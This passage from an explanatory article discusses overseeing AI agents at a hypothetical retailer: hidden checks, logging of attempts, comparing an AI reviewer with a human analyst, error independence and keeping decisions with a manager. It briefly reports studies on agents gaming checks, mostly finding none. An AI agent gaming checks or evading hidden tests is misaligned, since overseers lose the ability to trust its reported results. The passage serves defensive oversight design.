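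Agents don't always game the checks. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the results went against them. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an AI auditor found no cheating in the strongest models' final submissions. The researchers credit this partly to careful task design, which let the models see a practice score but never the score that counted.

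A company can do the same by hiding some of its checks from the agent. It should also log every attempt so that a reviewer can see how many tries a match took.

Employees can game checks too. A check that only tests whether the documentation changed, for example, would let a hurried programmer fix a typo and leave the outdated instructions in place. Anthropic's 90% figure therefore measures how often people edit the instructions, but not how often the edits are right.

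### When to hand a check to a machine

Suppose a finance analyst checks whether the agent's queries follow the official definitions, and the retailer is considering having an AI reviewer do this instead. It should first compare the two on the same cases. It could give both of them 40 wrong answers and 160 right ones, with these results:

| | Analyst | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 40 | 24 | 32 |
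| Right answers rejected, out of 160 | 8 | 16 |

The AI reviewer catches more errors but raises twice as many false alarms, so whether it is the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Measuring both requires testing it on sound work as well as flawed work. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent's own AI reviewer never accepted either paper and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But both papers were poor, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell poor papers from good ones or would have rejected any paper.

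The analyst's score matters because people make mistakes too. An AI reviewer has found more errors in a benchmark than an earlier expert audit did. On some questions, experts often disagree. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of research proposals and estimates that human researchers agree with its answer key 77% of the time, so a model that scored 77% would be doing about as well as they do.

The AI reviewer's errors should also be independent of the errors made by the agent that wrote the query. If the agent gives 50 wrong answers a week, a reviewer that misses 20% of them leaves 10 undetected, while one that shares the agent's misreadings and misses 80% leaves 40. To measure the reviewer's actual miss rate, the retailer should test it on mistakes the agent has made rather than planted ones.

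The retailer also needs to know what a failure would cost. A faulty automated check can miss every error of the same kind until someone notices, whereas a tired analyst may miss an error once. If the check lets through ten wrong answers a week for eight weeks, and each costs €50, the total is €4,000. The retailer might accept that risk when planning packing shifts, but a single missed error in a year-long discount could cost far more.

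After the handover, the analyst should keep reviewing a random sample, and the company should decide in advance what error rate would make it return the check to a person. A yearly audit would be too infrequent, given how fast accuracy fell at Anthropic. Regular reviews also help the analyst stay in practice. Grosso and colleagues argue that people can teach machines to analyze data properly only if they know how to do it themselves.

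An AI reviewer that meets all these conditions still has no authority to decide what the retailer does. The marketing manager could delegate a narrow decision, such as letting software stop the 10% code if profit per customer stays below €32 for two weeks. The manager would set that limit, could withdraw the permission at any time and would remain accountable for the result. If the software forecast that a 15% code would do better, it could recommend one, but the manager would have to approve it.
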